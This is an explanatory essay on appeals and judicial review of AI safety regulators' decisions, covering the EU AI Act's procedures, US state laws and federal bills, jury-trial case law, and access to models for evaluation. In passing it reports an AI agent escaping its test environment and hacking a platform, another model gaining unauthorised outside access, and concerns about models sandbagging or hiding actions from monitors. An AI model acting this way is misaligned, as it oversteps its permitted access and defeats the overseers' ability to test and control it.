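# Appeals and judicial review of AI safety regulators' decisions

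## What AI regulators decide and how their decisions can be challenged

An AI safety regulator is a public body with legal power over the companies that develop AI. It can demand documents from a developer, test an AI model (the trained program inside a product such as a chatbot), order changes to the model, take it off the market or fine the company. It can also choose not to act on a danger it has heard about. Any of these decisions can harm somebody, and most legal systems let the people affected ask the regulator itself, a court or a tribunal to review the decision. The main legal ways to do this are appeals and judicial review.

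Courts have decades of cases about the regulators of medicines, chemicals and nuclear plants but very few about AI regulators, because until recently hardly any regulator had power over AI models. Among other things, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, power over general-purpose AI models, meaning models able to perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission works through a department called the AI Office, which began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

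### The decisions and whom they hurt

A regulator first has to decide whether a model is dangerous enough for stricter rules. The EU calls such a model a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A model normally falls into this class if its training used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must then notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but must prove it. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Classification costs the provider money because it must test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A decision to leave a model out of the class slightly reduces everyone's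 protection without giving anyone in particular a grievance.

The regulator may next demand access to the model. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office may test what a model can do or tends to do when documents don't settle whether the provider complies, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may ask for source code and bring in outside experts. Providers worry about trade secrets and security, since each additional person with access could leak something. Losing a product is worse for a provider than disclosing code, but disclosure is harder to reverse because the experts will still know the code if a judge later finds the demand unlawful.

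Under *Article 93*, as published by the European Commission, the Commission may "request" that a provider meet its legal duties, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine. The Commission may request safeguards only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. Although withdrawal and recall are much harsher, the article sets no condition for them beyond the general one that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court might well demand strong evidence anyway, since EU law requires public measures to be proportionate. Withdrawal hurts the provider, the firms that built products on the model, and those firms' customers, even though the firms and customers did nothing wrong. Safeguards can hurt the same people less severely, for example when a filter blocks legitimate work.

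Only the provider can be fined. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, fines are capped at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They apply to intentional or negligent breaches, including refusing access and giving misleading answers. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

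Some regulators can also keep a product off the market by refusing it a licence. Neither the EU nor the United States licenses frontier models, the most capable models, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them. The EU has a similar control over a narrower group of products. A July 2026 amendment to the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes the AI Office responsible for the tests that certain high-risk AI systems must pass before sale. The Act uses "system" to mean a finished product with a model inside it. Refusal hurts the applicant and the customers who would have used the product. Delay favours the regulator in such a dispute, because the product stays off the market while the parties argue.

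Finally, a regulator can close a complaint without action. This hurts people who fear the danger or have already suffered from it, and it can hurt competitors that spent money on safety. How far they can even start a complaint depends on what they complain about:

- For AI systems, anyone may complain. In the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya publishes as *Article 85*, authorities must take such complaints "into account".
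- For the models underneath, the formal channel is open only to downstream providers, that is, businesses that build systems on somebody else's model, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).
- People who work with a provider can use a separate whistleblower tool for either.

A member of the public who thinks a model could help someone attack a hospital has no formal complaint procedure for the model itself. A national authority, by contrast, can ask the AI Office to look into a system the office supervises, and the office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines to act. *Recital 170*, in the European Commission's text, justifies the limited provision for citizens on the grounds that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people whose rights an AI system has affected.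 That may be true for someone rejected by a hiring program, but these remedies help less with a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

### Three routes of challenge

To illustrate the differences, suppose a regulator orders a company to withdraw an AI model. In testing, the model completed 12 of 40 tasks that involved breaking into a simulated power grid. The law allows such an order if a model poses "a serious risk to critical infrastructure". The company objects that the regulator's evaluators switched off the filters that ordinary customers face, and says the model completes only two of the tasks with the filters on.

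The company can ask for **reconsideration**, in which the regulator reviews its own decision. The company sends in the second set of results, and officials confirm, soften or cancel the order. This is quick and cheap, and the officials have the expertise to understand the results. But they may be the same officials who made the original decision, which would give them some interest in finding that it was correct.

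In a **merits appeal**, a court or tribunal considers the case afresh and may replace the regulator's decision with its own. The tribunal would hear experts from both sides on whether testing without filters is the right test, then form its own view of how serious the risk is. It might replace the withdrawal with an order to sell the model only to vetted customers. This route is the most favourable to the company. It is also the hardest for the tribunal, because its members must decide a technical question on which the experts disagree.

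In **judicial review**, a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, but does not remake the decision. The judge would ask whether the law gave the regulator this power, whether the company had a chance to respond, and whether officials considered the filters and had a rational reason to test without them. The judge would not ask whether the model is dangerous. If officials never considered the filters, the court annuls the order, but the regulator may issue the same order a month later with a paragraph explaining that determined attackers get around filters. The company would then lose its product despite having won its case. If the original order had included that explanation, the company would probably lose the case, even before a judge who would have chosen differently.

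Countries use different names for these procedures, and real systems combine them. Under the AI Act, judicial review is the general rule. The Court of Justice of the European Union can review all Commission decisions under the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 169* confirms. Review of fines is closer to a merits appeal, because the Court may cancel, reduce or increase the amount. Article 52 adds a limited form of reconsideration. A provider whose model the Commission has designated as a systemic risk may ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation.

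Because the reasons must be new, a provider can use reassessment to argue that its model is no longer a systemic risk, for instance because newer models have overtaken it, but not that the Commission was wrong on the day it decided. A provider that thinks the original decision was wrong has to go to court, and the EU treaties give it two months to do so. That deadline passes before the provider can ask for reassessment, so a cautious provider will sue early, even if it would have preferred to talk to the Commission.

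### Why review exists and what it costs

The most obvious reason for review is that regulators make mistakes, which are easy to make when evaluating AI. An evaluation measures what a model does under conditions the testers chose, and different conditions can give a very different result. Regulators also have few staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An understaffed office will sometimes miss things, and a company with its own researchers and a strong incentive to find the regulator's errors is a useful check on it.

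Review also guards against abuse. A regulator that can read source code and remove a product from a market of some 450 million people could favour a domestic rival or punish a company for its politics. For AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, the July 2026 amendment also lets officials enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission for this, the judge must check that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice may review the legality of the AI Office's decision.

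A third reason is legitimacy. Voters do not elect the officials who decide whether a model is too dangerous to sell, and much of the officials' reasoning is hard for outsiders to follow. Companies and citizens are more likely to accept a decision if an independent reviewer can make the officials explain it. For the public, this explanation is the main value of review, since a regulator can fail people by being too friendly with the industry as easily as by being too harsh on it.

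The first drawback of judicial review is delay. Large cases in the EU courts often take years, while developers replace their leading models within months. A court may therefore rule on whether the Commission could restrict a model when hardly anyone still uses it. By then, either the restriction has applied throughout the case and the company has permanently lost sales, or it has not applied and the public has been exposed to the risk for the model's whole useful life.

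Companies can also exploit the delay. A developer with billions in revenue can afford to contest every request, even when it expects to lose, to keep officials from examining its next model. A few lawsuits could be enough to occupy a unit of 36 people.

The third drawback, which is harder to observe, is that officials who expect a lawsuit after every firm decision may stop making firm decisions. The pressure is mostly toward leniency, since an order to withdraw a model gives a rich company a reason to sue, and a decision to leave the model alone usually gives nobody with comparable resources a reason to. A new regulator has other good reasons to talk first, so it is not necessarily a sign of this pressure that the AI Office described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred initial tool, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Talks can also lead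 to binding obligations, because if a provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments, the Act lets the Commission make them binding and close the matter. Christoph argues that this could produce real results without years of litigation, or else vague assurances that lead providers to believe the office wants to avoid conflict. There are too few cases so far to tell which.

### Who regulates frontier AI in December 2026

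The European Commission has the widest powers and exercises them directly over general-purpose models. Its AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, and systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

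The United States has no federal body that licenses frontier models, and the federal government relies on voluntary arrangements with developers. The binding safety rules are state laws. California's SB 53 applies most strictly to developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to Kodama and Chen, these companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for the largest developers, and a company has much less reason to fight over $1 million than over 3% of its turnover. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and has no power to license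 models or fine companies.

The first serious test of the EU's powers is under way. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip into January, according to *EU Readies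 First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

If the Commission goes ahead, the companies may first argue that it has no power over what happened. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and both incidents occurred during testing. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover them, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. Only the Court of Justice can settle the point, and it needs a case to do so. So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, reports that the Commission sent its first requests to model providers on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". A company that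 wants to challenge such a request in court has to show that it counts as a decision.

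## Who must go to court first, and whether there is a decision to challenge

Who must go to court first depends on whether the regulator's decision takes effect without a judge's approval. If it binds the company at once, a company that disagrees must ask a court to undo it. If it binds the company only after a judge agrees, the regulator must bring the case. If officials have only asked for something, a court may find that there is no decision to review, even if the company felt it had no choice.

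### Order first or court first

A regulator might want a model withdrawn because it completed 12 of 40 simulated attacks on a power grid. In an **order-first** design, the regulator issues the order, the model leaves the market that day, and the company must sue to bring it back. While the case runs, the company loses sales and the public is safe from the model, whether or not the regulator was right. In a **court-first** design, the regulator files a lawsuit and the company keeps selling the model until it loses in court. The public bears the risk of delay, and the company has a reason to prolong the case.

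The two designs also put the burden of proof on different sides, which matters most when the judge can't tell who is right. Suppose the experts disagree about whether attackers could get around the model's filters. An unsure judge will leave the order in place if the company has to prove it unreasonable, but will let the company keep selling if the regulator has to prove the danger. Evaluations of AI models often leave this kind of doubt, so the choice of design may decide more cases than the legal definition of a dangerous model.

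A court-first design suits penalties for past breaches, since nobody gets hurt while the parties argue about money. It is riskier in an emergency, although US judges can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or so if the evidence convinces them. The main argument for using it even in emergencies is that, under an order-first law, an official who wants to hurt a company can keep its product off the market for weeks without convincing anyone outside the government.

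### State laws and federal proposals

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are already law. The three federal texts are still proposals. Members of both parties introduced two of them in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* would give developers of frontier models safety duties and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The third proposal is a confidential draft by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which Politico obtained in October. The table orders these texts from the most court-first to the most order-first, with the EU's AI Act for comparison.

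| Text | Who has to go to court | The company's position until a judge rules |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The state attorney general, to collect a penalty | It owes nothing |
| Anthropic's draft | The federal government, to block a model | It may keep selling |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | The federal or a state attorney general, to collect a penalty or get an injunction | It owes nothing |
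| AI Kill Switch Act, shutdown orders | The company, within 60 days | It must obey |
| EU AI Act, restriction or withdrawal | The company, within two months | It must comply or risk a fine |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | The company, but only once the order is final | It must obey |

The state laws punish developers for what they have already done. The clause of SB 53 that Kodama and Chen quote bases the penalty on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. A developer accused of ignoring its own safety framework can wait for the attorney general to sue and prove it. SB 53 itself gives nobody the power to take a model off the market, so a slow case protects the public about as well as a fast one, except that it deters violations less.

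The FRONTIER Act treats ordinary duties in the same way, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day, but its emergency power works very differently. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, on a preliminary view that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the developer must obey immediately. It has until 11 March to apply for a hearing, and if it applies on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest. Before then, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on fresh findings. The developer may challenge the Secretary's reasons only after the final order, in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., so the model can be off the market for six weeks before any judge may review those reasons.

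At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, and must let the developer see all the information behind it. But the Secretary makes the final decision, and may choose the official who conducts the hearing. In court, the burden of proof shifts to the developer, who must show that the order is "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful. Under this test, the usual one in the US, the court checks whether the agency considered the relevant matters and explained its choice rationally. The court must set a timetable within ten days of the lawsuit, but the bill sets no deadline for the judgment, and the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it.

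Read literally, the bill also prevents courts from ever reviewing a provisional order that the Secretary lets lapse after 45 days, because no court may review a provisional order until a final one exists. The Secretary could not do this repeatedly, because a second provisional order needs materially different facts. Still, 45 days is a long time for a developer whose model will lead the market for only a few months. The only challenge the bill still allows is a claim that the emergency power itself violates the Constitution. A developer in this position would probably use it to argue that six weeks without access to a judge denies it due process.

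The AI Kill Switch Act is harsher than the FRONTIER Act in some respects and milder in others. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider a shutdown order, and must obey the order in the meantime. The department has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The bill provides no hearing before or after the order, which has no expiry date, but the company can go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill sets no standard of review, so the court would probably apply the usual one.

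The trigger is also narrower. The Secretary of Commerce could act on a risk under the FRONTIER Act, whereas Homeland Security could act only after an incident has occurred. Incidents include a model resisting a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or causing at least ten deaths. The sponsors introduced the bill after OpenAI's escaped agent hacked Hugging Face. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes one of them, Congressman Ted Lieu, as wanting the government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". But the definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the hack was part of a test. The government could reply that the test ended when the agent got out, since the bill defines red-teaming, one form of such testing, as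 taking place in a controlled environment. Because the order comes first, the model would be switched off while a court decided this.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft bill reverses the order by making the government go to court first. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine the developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the government would then need a judge in Washington to halt the model. The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent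 risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could even make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates made the same complaint and that Anthropic promised to revise the draft. The company would change the part that would override state laws, whose wording it called "not precise enough", but keep the requirement to go to court first.

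Anthropic's draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly because it requires a judge to find that a catastrophe is imminent before the government can act against a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary makes that finding, and a judge later checks whether it was rational. Imminent catastrophe is hard to prove when the model has not been released and the evidence consists of test results. Both texts use harm thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and require the risk to be imminent, though the FRONTIER Act covers somewhat more kinds of danger, including chemical and nuclear weapons.

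It is less clear whether the draft would make a model harder to stop than it is today. No current federal statute lets officials block a frontier model as such, so in one sense any power to do so would be new. But the government can now influence companies through contracts, export controls and informal pressure, and a statute that allows blocking "only" under strict conditions could reduce that influence. If that is the objection, it also applies to the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

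Anthropic supports the draft on the grounds that the government needs a power to block models and that the power needs limits. In a statement reproduced by Bot Mutiny, a company spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" and traced them to a framework the company published in June. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for legal authority over dangerous models, with rules "carefully designed to prevent government overreach". Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in a law under which its products stay on sale until it loses in court. It also has some experience of overreach, since it has had to sue the Pentagon for labelling it a supply-chain risk. That experience is a reasonable argument for involving a judge early, but the order could still take effect before a judge reviews it. A law could let the order bind immediately, to protect the public from the model,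 and lapse after, say, seven days unless the government had persuaded a judge by then. None of the three federal proposals does this.

The proposals would also affect who can enforce the rules. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers about risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. State attorneys general who opted in could still sue, but under the federal law. Their ability to sue would matter if a federal administration did not want to enforce that law.

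All three may fail to become law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later step. In September, Semafor described a separate Senate bill by Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Its sponsors had not made the text public, so they may make the most important choice between the two designs in a draft that outsiders can't read.

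### Fines and the right to a jury

The US Constitution limits order-first designs when the order is to pay money. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in the kinds of civil cases that the old English courts of "law" heard. Courts of "equity", which sat without juries, typically issued orders to do something or to stop doing it.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not fine people for fraud in its in-house proceedings. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the remedy was the most important factor, because civil penalties punish, and punishment was historically a matter for courts of law. The Court also considered that securities fraud closely resembles ordinary fraud, which juries have always dealt with. It left room for an exception for "public rights", such as immigration, tax collection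 and patents, but has never fully defined it. Justice Sotomayor warned in her dissent that the ruling could endanger more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose penalties.

The Court set a limit on 4 June 2026, in *FCC v. AT&T*. The Federal Communications Commission had ordered four phone companies to pay almost $200 million together for mishandling customers' location data. A company that receives such an order can pay and appeal to a court without a jury, which defers to the commission on the facts, or it can refuse to pay. If it refuses, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and if it does, the company gets a jury trial that starts from scratch. AT&T and Verizon paid, appealed, and argued that the commission had denied them a jury. They lost 8–1. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an agency may make the first finding without a jury if the finding is not binding. These orders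 were not binding because the commission couldn't collect the money itself, no interest built up, and an unpaid order could not count against the company elsewhere.

This surprised the carriers, which had treated the orders as compulsory. Justice Thomas agreed with the majority about juries but would have given the money back. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) quotes him as writing that the majority was punishing the companies "for complying with a government order". Together, the two judgments mean that other agencies can announce a fine before going to court, provided that nobody has to pay it until the government has won before a jury. According to the Congressional Research Service, at least eleven other federal statutes already work similarly. The drawback is that the agency depends on the Justice Department, which may have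 other priorities and let the case drop.

Most of the AI laws and bills are safe under these judgments. The Seventh Amendment does not bind the states, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the state attorney general to sue in any case. The FRONTIER Act requires the same of the federal attorney general. The AI Kill Switch Act is more doubtful. It would let Homeland Security "assess" up to $20 million a day on a company that disobeys a shutdown order, after a hearing inside the department. The bill gives the company no right to a fresh trial, which could make the penalty unconstitutional. *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*, in Notice & Comment, points out that the Supreme Court relied partly on an explicit right of this kind in the phone companies' case. The government could answer that a duty to switch off an AI model resembles nothing in the old common law, so it falls under the public-rights exception.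 The Court has accepted that argument for some modern statutory duties, but in *Jarkesy* it treated the exception with suspicion. Congress could avoid the problem by adding a sentence that guarantees a fresh trial.

*Jarkesy* probably doesn't apply to shutdown orders, because they require a company to stop doing something rather than to pay a fine. Oddly, a US agency may therefore be able to shut down a product worth billions without a jury trial, even though it needs one to impose a modest fine on the same company.

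Companies might also challenge the FRONTIER Act's penalties for disobeying an emergency order, which can reach $10 million a day. The attorney general would have to sue to collect them, but the court hearing that case could not reconsider whether the order was valid. A company that ignored the order because it thought the Secretary was wrong would therefore have no defence unless it had already won a separate lawsuit. The government's best precedent is *Yakus v. United States* (1944), which concerned wartime price controls. The Supreme Court let Congress send all challenges to the rules to one special court and forbid other courts from questioning them, even in criminal trials.

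### What counts as a decision

In all these designs, someone issues a formal order or files a lawsuit. Much AI oversight so far has involved neither, which makes it difficult to challenge.

In the United States, a company can usually sue an agency only over "final agency action". The leading case is *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), in which ranchers and irrigation districts in Oregon challenged federal wildlife officials' opinion that a water project threatened two endangered species of fish. The Supreme Court set two conditions. The action must complete the agency's decision-making, so a draft or a tentative view does not count. It must also determine rights or obligations, or have legal consequences. The wildlife opinion was only advice to the agency that ran the project, but that agency was safe from penalties for harming the fish only if it followed the advice. The Court held that this was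 enough of a legal consequence for the ranchers to sue.

Later cases show when an agency's action can be challenged. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), a couple could challenge the environmental agency's order to restore a piece of wetland before the agency had tried to enforce it, because penalties were mounting every day. In *FTC v. Standard Oil* (1980), an oil company could not challenge the agency's decision to open proceedings against it, because the proceedings, though expensive, had not yet decided anything. By this measure, a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act clearly has legal consequences but may not be the end of the decision-making. The bill removes the doubt by stating that the order is not final agency action.

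The EU courts apply a similar test. A company can challenge a measure only if it has binding legal effects that clearly change the company's legal position (*IBM v Commission*, 1981). IBM had tried to challenge the Commission's formal statement of its suspicions, and the Court of Justice dismissed the case because the statement only prepared a later decision. The EU treaties exclude recommendations and opinions from challenge, but a measure's label does not decide whether it is binding. A provider that refuses a Commission "request" to withdraw a model under the AI Act risks a fine, so the request is very likely a binding act.

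It is less clear whether model providers can challenge the "simple requests for information" that the Commission sent them in August. In competition cases, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though it may not give a false answer, and must reply only if the Commission adopts a formal decision. If the same holds here, a provider can't challenge the request in court and has to wait for the decision. But the AI Act also allows fines for failing to comply with a request for information, so a provider could argue that the request changed its legal position as soon as it arrived. This argument is plausible, but its success could also hurt providers, because the two-month deadline for suing would then run from every such request.

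### The White House framework and the Accord

The clearest example of informal oversight is the framework under which the US government reviews advanced AI models before release. The White House says it completed the framework on 1 August 2026 and that taking part is voluntary, but it has not published the text, the names of the companies or the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). This account is by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing for the documents and believes that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their models and which customers get access.

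Suppose officials ask a developer to hold back a model for two months, and the developer agrees because it wants to keep its government contracts. If it later sued, it might meet the first condition of *Bennett*, since the officials had made up their minds. On the second, the judge would ask what law the developer would have broken by releasing the model anyway. If there is none, the request was only advice, not final agency action. An EU court would probably reach the same result, because pressure alone does not change anyone's legal position. The phone companies made a related complaint in *FCC v. AT&T*, that nobody wants to "thumb its nose at its principal regulator", but the Supreme Court was not persuaded.

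Suing the White House is harder still. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency" under the statute that provides for this kind of court challenge. Staff who only advise the President are not agencies either. The developer would therefore need a decision by a department such as Commerce. There would be one if a department attached a consequence to the framework, for example by refusing an export licence to a company that skipped the review. The company could then challenge the refusal and, through it, the framework.

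Companies have one way around the requirement of a final decision, which is to argue that officials used threats to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a state commission had sent book distributors letters about "objectionable" books and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the Supreme Court found that its threats violated free speech. The Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies in order to suppress speech. A developer could rely on these cases if it showed a threat and persuaded the court that speech was at stake. Both points are easier to argue when the government wants to punish a company's opinions than when it wants to test a model for dangerous abilities.

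The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more public but no easier to challenge. It is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January.

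A company that misses the December deadline breaks a promise but apparently not the law, so the Accord fails the second condition of *Bennett* and would also fail the EU test. The January standards could be different if a department issues them and then makes contracts or licences depend on them. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it might sue one that advertised its compliance while ignoring the Accord. The duty broken would then come from consumer law, with the Accord as evidence of what the company had promised. Members of the public who find the commitments too weak are in a worse position, since they would be challenging something the government did not do.

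The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for the federal government to limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other federal action with that "purpose or effect". An informal, unenforceable request to delay a release might well qualify. Officials could avoid the clause by giving another reason for the request, such as trade policy, or no reason at all. A developer that values its relations with the government may also prefer to wait two months rather than sue.

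The only lawsuit so far about the August framework that bears on its legal status concerns access to documents. Protect Democracy requested them in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records without showing personal harm. On 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The same day, it requested a preliminary injunction, which would make the government act before the case is over. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that the organisation called the framework a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The motion was still undecided when Allen described the case on 2 September.

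Even if Protect Democracy wins completely, it would get only documents, because the court does not have to decide whether the framework is lawful. Those documents could still matter a great deal to anyone who wants to challenge the framework itself. A court would have a decision to review if they show that a company needs approval before it can release a model or faces a penalty for refusing the review, but not if they show only friendly meetings and optional tests.

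## What the company is owed before the decision

Most legal systems give a company a chance to respond before a regulator makes a formal decision against it. This hearing, often held only in writing, may change the officials' minds, and it produces much of the evidence a court will later use to judge the decision. A US court normally looks only at the administrative record, meaning the documents the regulator had when it made the decision, so if a company discovers a flaw in a safety test a month later, the judge may refuse to consider it.

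EU courts are less strict about new objections. In *Knauf Gips v Commission* (2010), the Court of Justice held that a company accused of joining a cartel could dispute points in court that it had not disputed before the Commission. But judges still assess whether a decision was sound when officials made it, and evidence the officials never saw is weak proof that they reasoned badly.

A company can also win a case because its hearing was unfair. In 2013 the Commission blocked the parcel company UPS from buying its rival TNT, relying partly on an economic model of future prices. UPS had seen an earlier version of the model but not the final one. In 2019, when FedEx had already bought TNT, the Court of Justice confirmed that the decision was void because UPS had lost a chance to defend itself better.

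The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for AI models. The Commission published a draft in March 2026, took comments until 9 April and adopted the final text in July. The rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), about a week after the AI Office began enforcing the Act.

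### Access to the model

An evaluation begins with a formal demand for access. Under the European Commission's text of Article 92, the demand must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. Officials may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its own tests and safeguards. This dialogue is still optional, although BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted to make it compulsory because officials might learn from it that they need less access.

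The access can extend beyond source code to the servers that run the model and to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Officials may also change the state of the system during a test, and may get every level of access that the provider's employees have. BSA objected that hostile states and criminals target weights, and that governments with weaker security would demand the same access. It proposed testing through a controlled connection or in a secure environment in the developer's custody.

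Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supported deep access on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. He cited the evaluation group METR, which warned in April 2025 that its test of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that it could have missed deliberate underperformance. The two sides' positions are partly compatible, because officials could examine the weights inside a secure environment without taking a copy. The regulation doesn't require this arrangement, but each demand must set the conditions of access, so a provider can ask for it.

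In a small concession to industry, the final text now requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had asked for the stricter words "necessary and proportionate", as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports. The association also complained that a provider could not contest the terms before it had to comply, and it still cannot. A provider that finds a demand excessive must comply, risk a fine, or persuade a court to suspend the demand in time.

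The Commission may also require a provider to switch off logs that would record what the testers do. Uuk welcomed this because a provider that watches the tests could adjust the model's behaviour to them. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, objected in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that logs are a basic security measure and that the AI Act requires strong cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. The draft would have let the Commission order providers to "disable and remove" logging, but the final text mentions only disabling it.

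If outside experts carry out the evaluation, the Commission must consider their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, and the experts must declare their interests, as Uuk had recommended. He also wanted to ban them from taking jobs with model providers for a year afterwards, but the final text does not include that ban.

CCIA Europe had complained that providers could not object to an expert, for instance one with ties to a competitor. Providers may now submit "reasoned observations" about an appointed expert. The Commission may dismiss the expert in response only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the legal criteria, and even then it doesn't have to. Objecting is still worthwhile, because a judge who later hears a claim of bias will want to know whether the company raised it at the time.

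### The findings and the file

The Commission can demand documents and test a model without opening formal proceedings. If it wants to impose a fine, it opens proceedings and must then send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has no right to see the evidence before those findings arrive, so it may spend a year answering questions without knowing what the officials have.

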